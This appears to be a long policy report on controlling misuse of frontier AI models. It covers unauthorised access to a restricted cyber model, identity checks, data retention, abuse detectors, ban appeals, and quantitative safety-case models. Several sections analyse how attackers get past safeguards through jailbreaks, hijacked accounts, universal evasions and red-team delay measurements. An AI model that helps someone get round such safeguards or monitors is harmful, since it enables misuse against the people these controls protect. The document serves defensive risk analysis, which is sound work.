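Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to large partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and around 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the project as an attempt to give defenders a head start.

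On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped the group.

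Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The company doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation.

The group's account of how it used the model is reassuring but hard to check. Its members said they were curious, and Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's finding that they had not used it for cybersecurity purposes. People who show a journalist what they have done are probably less dangerous than people who keep quiet, so this group is a poor guide to who else might have got in. Lindner concluded that China must already have access too. The incident makes that more plausible but is not evidence that it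 happened.

If Bloomberg's report is right, the access lasted at least two weeks, since Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group still had it when the story appeared. The model had one of the shortest customer lists of any major AI model, yet during that time people who had passed none of Anthropic's checks were using it. They were as anonymous to Anthropic as visitors to a website without a login. One incident can't show how common such leaks are, but it is strong evidence that the number of approved customers can be a poor measure of how many people have access.

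Anthropic's current rules address part of the problem. An organisation that relies on outside testers can't add them to its own account for Red Team Access, because the testing firm has to apply for itself. That rule covers customers' contractors, but the contractor in the Mythos case worked for Anthropic, so the provider has to apply equally strict controls to its own suppliers.

### Anonymous people behind a verified customer

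A company can pass every check and then connect the model to a public website that anyone can use without identifying themselves. Suppose one of the 200 organisations on the hypothetical verified service launches an app with a million users. If one in 10,000 people attempts misuse, the app brings 100 attackers, compared with one among the 10,000 named staff at all 200 organisations.

Both cyber programmes have strict rules about customers using their access to serve others. Anthropic lets approved customers use the access only for their own organisation's security unless they obtain separate approval for each service or product. It will consider a managed service in which the customer's staff operate the model, check the results and deliver only finished work. It will also consider some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications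 for products that let users write their own prompts, and it can remove a customer who serves others without permission.

OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from extending their access to clients, outside users or public products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate scheme that security companies can apply to. Approved partners such as Accenture and Cloudflare can build the models into what they sell, but the access stays with the partner. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a similar route, first through the company's own security product and later through partners' tools.

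If partners follow the rules, verified enterprise access replaces many anonymous users with a smaller number of trained operators. A client could still deceive a partner about who owns the system it wants tested, but persuading a professional whose firm could lose its access is harder than writing a prompt.

Ordinary enterprise services usually have looser rules, because customers buy model access largely to build things for the public. An end-user identifier, such as the coded username that OpenAI recommends, can help the provider see that one visitor sent 50 of the suspicious requests. The provider can then ask the customer to deal with that person instead of shutting down the app for everyone. If 100 of the app's million users are attackers, shutting it down would cut off 9,999 innocent people for every attacker.

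The identifier is only as reliable as the customer's sign-up process, because a banned attacker who opens a new account also gets a new identifier. If the app has no login, a session number connects only the requests within one visit. A dishonest customer could also send false identifiers. The analyst Avivah Litan, speaking to IT Brew, contrasted OpenAI's 2025 check of organisations with Microsoft's login system, which works with the identity systems enterprises already use. Microsoft's system helps to identify employees but doesn't cover the customer's own customers.

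### Knowing the customer and seeing less

Enterprise providers often know more about their customers than consumer services do, but can see less of what those customers write. Many banks, hospitals and law firms must legally keep information confidential, so they ask for zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. OpenAI excludes these customers' content from the logs it uses to monitor abuse, with rare exceptions such as images that may show child sexual abuse.

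| Arrangement | What the provider usually knows about the user | What the provider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | An email address, often a payment card | Stored prompts and outputs |
| Enterprise account with retention | The employer and the work account | Stored prompts and outputs, within the contract's limits |
| Enterprise account with zero data retention | The employer and the work account | Each request as it arrives |
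| Public app on an enterprise account | The app's owner, perhaps a coded identifier | Depends on the owner's retention terms |

A provider may be able to reread its conversations with a user it knows only by a username, but not those with a named employee of a major bank. This makes it more likely to recognise suspicious behaviour by the anonymous user. If it does recognise suspicious behaviour by the employee, however, it is more likely to find the person responsible.

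Under zero data retention, the provider's software can still check each request and answer, refuse the worst requests, and record that an account triggered a warning. But it can't go back to an apparently harmless request after a later one reveals its purpose. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the examples of attackers who try hundreds of small variations on a prompt, and of espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

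For that reason, Anthropic has required customers to accept 30 days of retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even if they had zero data retention for other models. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Employees can read business customers' content only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days. An attacker who spreads harmless-looking steps over several months may therefore take the later steps after Anthropic has deleted the record of the early ones.

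The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention, but an organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention. These customers have passed strict checks, but Anthropic has agreed to see less of their work even though the programme loosens its models' safeguards for them.

Many businesses buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from the developer, and these companies may hold the contract, the login records and the stored data. OpenAI warned in April that on such platforms it may be less able to directly see who is making a request, in what environment or for what purpose, and that it might restrict its permissive models there. In August, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that both tiers were available on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service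 for using AI models.

Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety warnings that Anthropic normally requires, so Anthropic offers its programme there only to organisations with a retention exemption. Oddly, these are the customers whose content Anthropic can see least.

### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Both companies have looked for ways to compare requests over time without holding the content themselves. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores the data in its own cloud account and can control the encryption keys. Automated systems search a moving window of recent activity for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them without any Anthropic employee reading the content.

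Anthropic designed this with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries, and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, the company gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so they got more privacy before the monitoring meant to make it safe was in place.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full warning, while OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

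OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have moved closer together since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted them. Anthropic now offers a way to avoid storing the data itself, and OpenAI requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing. Both companies have accepted that checking each request on its own is not enough for their most capable models.

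How well customer-held monitoring works will depend on the threat the customer faces. A bank wants to know if somebody has stolen its credentials, and its security team can easily check whether the employee named in a warning was at work at the time. The bank also has good reason to investigate a dishonest employee, but it may not learn of the misuse if that employee is the person who reads the warnings.

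This monitoring is much less useful if the customer is the attacker. A company that obtained its access for espionage will not report itself, however clear the warnings are. OpenAI's limited signal still gives some protection, because OpenAI could suspend the company without reading anything. But it would have to rely on its software being right or ask the customer for evidence, and it might not be able to tell an innocent customer that refused to share confidential files from a guilty one.

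## What scale and identity checks do to detection and to honest users

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when abuse is rare, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If each of the 100 million users on the invented open service sends ten messages a day, the provider has a billion messages to check. If one in a million is abusive, a detector that catches 99% of abusive messages finds 990 of the 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of honest messages, it raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

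Let b be the share of messages that are abusive, t the share of abusive messages the detector catches, and f the share of honest messages it wrongly flags. Then

**share of alarms that are real = bt/(bt + (1 − b)f)**

When b is tiny, this is close to bt/f. Raising t from 99% to 100% would barely help, because nearly all of the problem comes from false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in a million. An f of 0.1% isn't unusually high. The newest classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which would still be 500,000 wrong refusals in a billion messages.

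On the verified service, 10,000 named staff each send 100 messages a day, a million in total. With the same detector and the same proportion of abuse, the provider gets an average of one abusive message a day and about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, about ten full-time reviewers could read them all, compared with about 10,400 for the open service.

Review costs the same per message on both services, so a large provider could match the small one if it earned as much from each message. Free consumer accounts don't earn that much. The verified service also has more context. Its alarms average five a day for each of the 200 organisations, and a colleague can find out in a minute whether the employee had a good reason to ask. A reviewer at the open service may have only a username and a strange request to go on.

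Identity checks can make each alarm less likely to be real, even if the detector works as well as before, because they reduce the proportion of messages that are abusive. If they cut that proportion to one in ten million, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

A provider can't safely ban people for a single flag. Someone who sends ten honest messages a day has a 97% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once within a year, assuming that the errors are independent. Providers therefore have to combine several signals before they act, or accept a stricter threshold that misses more abuse. If a stricter detector caught only 70% of the abuse but wrongly flagged one honest message in 100,000, the open service would flag 700 abusive messages and 10,000 honest ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct.

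### What a large service can learn from its traffic

A high volume of messages also helps the provider, because engineers need examples of abuse to train a detector and measure how often it fails. If one message in a million is abusive, the open service receives 1,000 examples in a day, while the verified service would need almost three years to receive as many.

The provider of a large service also discovers new attacks sooner. Suppose one message in a million uses a new evasion and each provider notices one use in 100. On average, the open service's provider will notice the evasion after about 2.4 hours, and the verified service's provider after 100 days. Attackers get about 100 uses on either service before anyone notices, but the open service's provider can start on a fix months earlier. If both services run the same model, the verified service can have that fix too, so it benefits from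 the same users who supply its lone attacker with evasions.

AI companies don't appear to have published figures on how their detection improves with volume. The closest evidence is that 84% of Anthropic's reports of child abuse material in the first half of 2026 came from matches to images that investigators already knew. Past cases help a provider find new copies, but a provider with few users can also use a shared database of known images. The figure is therefore better evidence that sharing data helps detection than that having many users does.

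Social networks provide better evidence on comparing accounts. Researchers bought Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, and Twitter used them to find and suspend several million more. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes an Instagram user who posted two threats against a journalist. Meta disabled that account and others linked to the same person, two of which had also targeted the journalist.

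The same case also shows that relying on volume is risky, because a company can hold plenty of information about a user and still fail to put it together. The account had more than 70,000 followers, and Meta had already restricted it ten times. Yet Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and after the first complaint it removed only a different, abusive post.

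### What appeals can show about wrongful bans

Successful appeals against bans give some idea of how often a provider bans users by mistake. Anthropic published the following figures for the first half of 2026, and its previous update covered the second half of 2025.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
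| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Appeals rose about as fast as bans, but the share that succeeded more than tripled. The figures don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or became better at correcting them.

It would be wrong to conclude that only 0.37% of the bans were mistakes. About 96.5% of the banned accounts never produced an appeal, and some of their owners may have been innocent people who gave up or simply opened another account. Reviewers can also reject a justified appeal. Leaving aside any guilty users who won their appeals,

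**reversals = wrongful bans × share who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed**

The published totals fit a wrongful-ban rate of 0.5% as well as they fit one of 3%. Anthropic would have reversed about 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans if 0.5% were wrong, 80% of the wrongly banned users appealed and 92% of those who appealed won. It would have reversed about the same number if 3% were wrong, a third of those users appealed and 37% of them won.

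Repeat sign-ups may distort the total number of bans too. If nine-tenths of the banned accounts had been opened in bulk by fraudsters, the reversals would equal 3.7% of the remaining bans. Some reversals may also be of bans from the previous period. Anthropic could estimate the share of mistaken bans much better by having staff re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans, including ones nobody had appealed. If they found 30 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 4%.

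Anthropic's reversal rate looks low compared with those of the large platforms. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed. That total includes removed posts as well as suspended accounts, so the comparison is rough. A low rate could mean that a company makes few mistakes, that many users who broke the rules appeal, or that its reviewers are reluctant to admit errors.

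### Meta's disputed bans

Independent reviewers have struggled to check Meta's bans. Under EU law, users can take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions aren't binding. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions on all the platforms it covers. More than 5,000 of them were within the centre's remit. By the end of March 2026, platforms had supplied the disputed content in fewer than 150 of these cases. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review.

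That 35% is a poor estimate of how many bans are wrong. People who feel badly treated are more likely to complain, and platforms may be quicker to hand over content when it supports their decision. In most of the other cases the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had sent nothing, so those rulings are weak evidence of who was right. According to MyJoyOnline, Meta provided the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about account bans.

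The individual cases from 2026 are more troubling than the statistics. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and did not allow another. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff, but got the accounts back only when the newspaper intervened.

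Meta answered that its new AI moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. That is a reasonable defence of the new tools, but Meta's figures don't include how many innocent people lose their accounts. If the tools made 13% fewer mistakes per decision but judged 20% more accounts, total mistakes would still rise by about 4%.

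More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. The number of wrongful bans could plausibly be that large, though the signatures don't measure it. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member Michael McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts every year. Most are probably fake, but if one ban in every 10,000 were a mistake, Meta would ban 100,000 innocent people for each billion accounts it disabled.

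Appeals can fail, as detectors can. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the Instagram case, many from people who said they couldn't appeal or never got an explanation. It wants platforms to give detailed reasons, let users argue their case in writing, and prioritize human review of difficult cases. These demands are sensible for AI companies too. The board is still working out what good practice looks like, and on 2 December it took up another case, in which Meta had disabled an account that had posted nothing except a profile picture, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

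### Identity checks for ordinary Claude users

In 2026 Anthropic began asking some consumers to verify their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* gives three reasons: preventing abuse, enforcing usage policies and meeting legal obligations. As in the Cyber Verification Program, users need a photo ID and sometimes a selfie. A company called Persona runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes.

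It is unclear how many users have to verify their identity. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said in June that the checks applied only to a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and were meant to let those users appeal instead of suspending them outright. Under Anthropic's own guidance, a prompt may also appear when someone uses certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, so users who are not suspected of anything might also have to show a passport.

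Offering an identity check instead of an immediate ban could help honest users who are wrongly flagged. But someone flagged for asking about poisons can prove her identity in five minutes and still be unable to prove that she is writing a detective novel, unless a person reads her explanation.

### Privacy, breaches and exclusion

Honest users give up some privacy even if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's updated privacy policy covers facial geometry templates, which may count as biometric data under US state privacy laws (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*). People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and politics, and a leak or a court order can do more damage once a passport is tied to those conversations.

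Persona holds the images on Anthropic's behalf, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will hand data over when the law requires.

Using an outside company doesn't remove the risk of a breach. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into 5CA, a customer service contractor. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimated that the hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek. The affected users had sent their IDs to appeal decisions about their age, so the breach exposed people trying to correct a possible mistake. A similar leak from an AI company's appeals process could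 also reveal whom the company had suspected of misuse.

Deleting identity documents quickly limits the damage if they leak. When Discord tested a new verification system on a small number of users, it allowed storage for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). Under that rule, a service that checks 1,000 people a day would hold at most 7,000 people's documents, compared with 365,000 if it kept them for a year. However, quick deletion also makes it harder to review a disputed check.

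Some honest people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic accepts IDs from most countries, but not photocopies, digital driving licences or temporary paper documents. These restrictions make sense as a defence against forgery, but they also exclude people who are waiting to replace a lost passport or have never had a photo ID. Others could pass but won't, because they distrust the company or don't think it's worth the trouble. Wikis lost about a third of their good edits when they began requiring just a username, so the number of people who refuse a passport check could be large.

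An identity check also gives the provider information unrelated to misuse, such as nationality. In October 2026, Russian citizens living in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia complained that Anthropic had blocked their Claude accounts after they verified themselves with Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes one man who had paid for his subscription two days earlier and was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available.

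The cause of the bans is uncertain, and Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published them. Anthropic's list of supported regions doesn't mention citizenship, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check even though Claude isn't available in China either. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so we can't tell from complaints on social media how often Russian passports lead to a ban.

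Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic bars employees of companies registered in unsupported countries, even if they work elsewhere. Anthropic may also ban accounts created in an unsupported country. Either rule could explain bans on Russians abroad without any rule against Russian citizens. One user in Georgia received only a letter about unspecified "signals", which gave him nothing specific to dispute. If any of these bans was a mistake, the user had little chance of proving it.

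### Powerful capabilities or general tools?

Supporters of identity checks think that the danger of some models justifies the inconvenience. Anthropic argues that being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who uses it. This argument is strongest where a single misuse could do great harm, because banning the user afterwards would be too late to prevent it. Checks can also benefit honest professionals, such as security testers in the two companies' cyber programmes.

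Opponents see identity checks as close to requiring a licence to ask questions. Most people use chatbots for tasks like editing letters or understanding a diagnosis, and word processors and medical encyclopedias don't require ID. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, a digital-rights critique, calls age-verification mandates "a censorship and surveillance nightmare". It concerns a social platform, but the worry also applies to chatbots, especially for people with reason to fear their government. Determined attackers can avoid the checks by using downloadable models that require no ID.

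Much of the disagreement over identity checks depends on whether a provider can separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones. Most people will never notice a check that applies only to advanced hacking help. But if every good model can do dangerous things, requiring identification for powerful capabilities will gradually mean requiring it from everyone.

The middle course is to ask for identification only from flagged accounts or for risky capabilities, which could spare most honest users the check. Suppose the open service, with 100 million users of whom 10,000 are attackers, checks only flagged accounts. In this example, whose rates are all invented, a detector correctly flags 99% of the attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The service then loses 10% of the honest users and 80% of the attackers it checks.

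| Policy | People asked for ID | Honest users lost | Attackers' accounts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | 100 million | 10 million | 8,000 |
| Check flagged accounts only | 110,000 | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| Ban every flagged account | None | 100,000 | 9,900 |

Checking only flagged accounts stops almost as many attackers' accounts as checking everyone, and loses a thousandth as many honest users. But if the detector flagged only half of the attackers' accounts, the check would stop 4,000 instead of 7,900.

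False alarms also affect some people more than others. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who studies malware will set off more of them than someone planning a holiday. A single fault can also affect many people with similar views at once. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Instagram removed content linked to the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics called it suppression. Discord plans to estimate users' ages from their activity and to ask for a face scan or ID only when the estimate is missing or suggests a child. This would put more of the burden on people with little history on the service.

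Checking flagged accounts has another weakness when accounts are cheap. An attacker who is asked for a passport can abandon the account and buy another for 30 cents, while an honest customer may have years of work in theirs. The attacker will also have made some attempts before being asked. Checking every account before it can use a risky capability works better on both counts, because an attacker needs an accepted identity for each new account and can't make any attempts without one.

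Capability checks are therefore the better choice for narrow, dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking, if the provider can tell when a request needs those abilities. For ordinary conversation, the evidence that checks reduce misuse is too weak to justify collecting millions of passports. Checks on flagged accounts are easier to defend there, especially if people without the right documents can explain themselves to a human reviewer instead.

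## Comparing an open consumer service with a verified enterprise service, with numbers

An open consumer service could have millions of times as many successful attackers as a verified enterprise service, mostly because it has many more users. The two invented services differed only in size when this report introduced them. A fuller comparison must also include identity checks, which may discourage some attackers and make it more expensive for the rest to replace banned accounts.

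In this comparison, we assume that both services run the same model behind the same safeguards. As in the earlier example of account prices, the chance of success per attempt is 0.1%, the chance of a ban is 5%, and the attacker has $100 to spend, but that budget is now per year. It buys 333 accounts on the open service but only two accepted identities on the verified one, which gives the values of P below.

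| | Open service | Verified service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who attempt misuse in a year (m) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Chance that an attacker succeeds (P) | 99.9% | 3.9% | 26 |
| Successful attackers a year (N × m × P) | 9,990 | 0.004 | About 2.6 million |

At that rate, one of the verified service's own users would succeed about once in 250 years.

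The gap is the product of three differences: 10,000 times as many users, ten times the willingness to attempt misuse, and 26 times the chance of success for attackers who can keep buying new accounts. The number of users matters more than the other two combined. If the provider imposed the same identity checks on all 100 million users, with the same effects, about 39 attackers a year would still succeed. With no checks and only 10,000 users, an average of one a year would succeed.

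### Adding hijacked accounts

The calculation so far assumes that all the verified service's attackers passed its checks. Suppose that criminals also hijack 1% of its accounts, or 100 accounts, in a year, and that each hijacker attempts misuse from one stolen account until an attempt succeeds or the provider bans the account. Each hijacker's chance of success (q) is about 2%, so about two of them succeed, which is about 500 times the expected number of successful insiders.

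Relative to its size, the verified service now looks worse than the open one, with one successful attacker for every 5,000 users compared with one for every 10,000. Criminals hijack accounts on open services too, but this may not add many attackers there, because someone who can buy a working account for 30 cents gains little by stealing one.

The verified service becomes much riskier if the provider loosens its safeguards for trusted users. If the chance that an attempt succeeds (s) rises from 0.1% to 10%, the number of hijackers who succeed before being banned rises to about 69 of the 100. The insider figure rises only to 0.09.

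| Accounts hijacked in a year | Successful hijackers, s = 0.1% | Successful hijackers, s = 1% | Successful hijackers, s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 accounts) | 2 | 17 | 69 |
| 0.1% (10 accounts) | 0.2 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% (1 account) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

A provider that loosens its safeguards this much has to cut hijacking about 35-fold to get back to two successes a year. Cutting it a hundredfold, to 0.01%, brings the average below one success a year but leaves about an even chance of at least one. For the most permissive models, 10% is a low value of s. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, which rarely refuses, nearly all hijackers would succeed.

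Once a service vets its users reasonably well, the provider will usually gain more from better account security than from stricter vetting. With ordinary safeguards, halving the number of dishonest applicants who get in would prevent 0.002 successes a year, while halving the number of hijacked accounts would prevent one a year. Short-lived keys and hardware passkeys therefore help more than a second interview with applicants such as penetration testers. The initial checks still matter, because without them attackers could sign up for their own accounts.

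### How much depends on the guesses

The hardest input to defend is the guess that verified users are a tenth as willing to attempt misuse as other users. South Korea's real-name rule, the best available guide, coincided with a fall of only 28% in posts with swear words, and a programme that offers fewer refusals may attract people who mean harm. But the guess has little effect on the comparison. If verified users were as willing to attempt misuse as anyone else, the insider figure would be 0.04 instead of 0.004, still far below the figure of two for hijackers. Insiders would match the hijackers only if about one in 200 of them attempted misuse.

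The open service's total number of successful attackers is much more sensitive to assumptions than the verified service's. Each attacker has a 99.9% chance of success only if they buy hundreds of accounts, and most bored teenagers would give up after losing one. If 99% of the attackers never replaced a banned account and the other 1% bought all 333, the number of successful attackers would fall from 9,990 to about 290. That would still be roughly 150 times as many as on the verified service, down from 5,000 times.

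The chance of a ban (d) may be well below 5% when the requests look like ordinary professional work. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. If d were 1%, about nine of the 100 hijackers would succeed with ordinary safeguards and 92 with the looser ones. A flag may not lead to a ban, so d may have been even lower for that hacker.

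The formula also assumes that a ban takes effect at once. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that used hijacked access to AI models to generate nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Those requests may not have been attempts to get past safeguards. But if a thief made independent attempts at that rate for two minutes before being banned, a safeguard that fails once in 100,000 attempts would have about an 86% chance of failing at least once.

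### A safety case based on attackers' time

All these totals count people who get past the safeguards, and many of them would do little damage. Clymer and colleagues estimate the harm itself in an example safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. In their example, a hypothetical developer's model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and safeguards reduce that risk mainly by wasting the novices' time.

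The model has four main ingredients: the number of attempts a year (a), the time each attacker is willing to invest, the time it takes to evade the safeguards, and the average harm from a successful attempt (D). If f(t) describes how attackers' time investments are distributed, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t, the expected yearly harm is

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

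The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, from those who give up after a few weeks to those who persist for a year. The developer calculates R with and without the model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds. Experts on the threat estimate a, D and the distribution of time. They also use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate how much it would help an attacker if it had no safeguards.

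Safeguards enter as a delay. Suppose that an attacker who can make Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unguarded model, and that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days. Then

**p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)**

Attackers facing safeguards eventually make the same progress, but it takes them longer, and some give up first. In the following invented example, attackers spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work, so they need 90 days to do what would take 30 days without safeguards.

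| Time the attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Chance of success, no model | Chance of success, unguarded model | Chance of success, guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 40% | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| 300 days | 10% | 5% | 40% | 16% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 12.5% | 3.6% |

The value for 30 days with safeguards is zero because the safeguards reduce 30 days of effort to the equivalent of ten, and the paper assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. With ten attempts a year, the averages imply 0.09 successes without the model, 1.25 with the unguarded model and 0.36 with the guarded one. The guarded model therefore adds 0.27 successes a year. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the added risk would be $270 million a year, which the developer would compare with its threshold.

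To estimate E(r), the developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. It records how many requests each tester gets answered over time and scores each answer between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The testers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and be well paid for finding weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues would exclude testers who own shares in the developer, because they might prefer not to delay a release.

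The developer measures the delay caused by bans separately, because testers who kept losing accounts would spend less time looking for evasions and their results would be more erratic. In the main test, testers keep their accounts. The developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, a different red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the know-your-customer check, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester would have lost four accounts and replacing each takes three days, the developer adds 12 days.

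This penalty is the time, rather than the money, needed to get another account. If the testers only tried to open new accounts, it would not reflect hijacking well, because someone with many stolen passwords might replace an account in minutes.

### When a universal evasion appears

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak appears that makes the guarded model as helpful as an unguarded one. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. The researchers ran the simulation many times and recorded how the yearly risk changed.

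With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold. The hypothetical developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing such a danger, so it would have acted in time. Risk rises slowly because a novice can need months of help to complete an attempt, even after an evasion appears. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if the evasion let people cause large-scale harm within days.

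Three months is less reassuring for a service that is growing or attracting new attackers. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, and the simulation assumes that news of the evasion doesn't change how often people make attempts. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, but argues that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. A cautious value for the number of attempts, a, would be based on the largest audience the service might reach, including people who would join because they had heard about the evasion.

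Harm is proportional to a, so the effect of wider access is easy to calculate if m stays constant. Suppose the ten attempts in the invented example came from a pilot with a million users. At 100 million users there would be 1,000 attempts, and yearly successes with the guarded model would rise from 0.36 to 36, even though the safeguards were just as effective. This calculation may exaggerate the growth for rare, highly motivated attackers, who might have joined the pilot as soon as it opened.

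A shared evasion can increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. If the safeguards fail in the invented example, the number of successes per year eventually rises from 0.36 to 1.25, or about 3.5-fold. If the evasion also triples the number of attempts, successes rise to 3.75 per year, more than ten times the original figure. Risk would probably also cross the threshold sooner. If risk rose in a straight line and tripling the attempts made it rise three times as fast, it would cross the threshold in one month instead of three, leaving the developer no margin. Newcomers would need at least two weeks to make any progress, so the real delay would probably be between one and three months.

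Later work treats the number of attackers as something AI can change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out nine models of cyberattacks, which include estimates of how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. This suits an open service better than a fixed *a* does, but experts have to guess more numbers. Clymer and colleagues already call their simpler version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

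### Frequent harms and catastrophic ones

The same number of successful attackers can be tolerable for one kind of misuse and far too high for another. For frequent, limited harms such as petty fraud, the total loss matters, and nobody expects the provider to prevent every case. If each successful attacker on the open service steals $1,000, the yearly loss is about $10 million, and a safeguard that stops 90% of these attackers prevents about $9 million of it.

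The important figure for a catastrophe is the chance that it happens at least once. Suppose one in 1,000 successful evasions leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If the average number of such attacks a year is x, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − exp(−x).

| Service | Successful attackers a year | Fraud losses at $1,000 each | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
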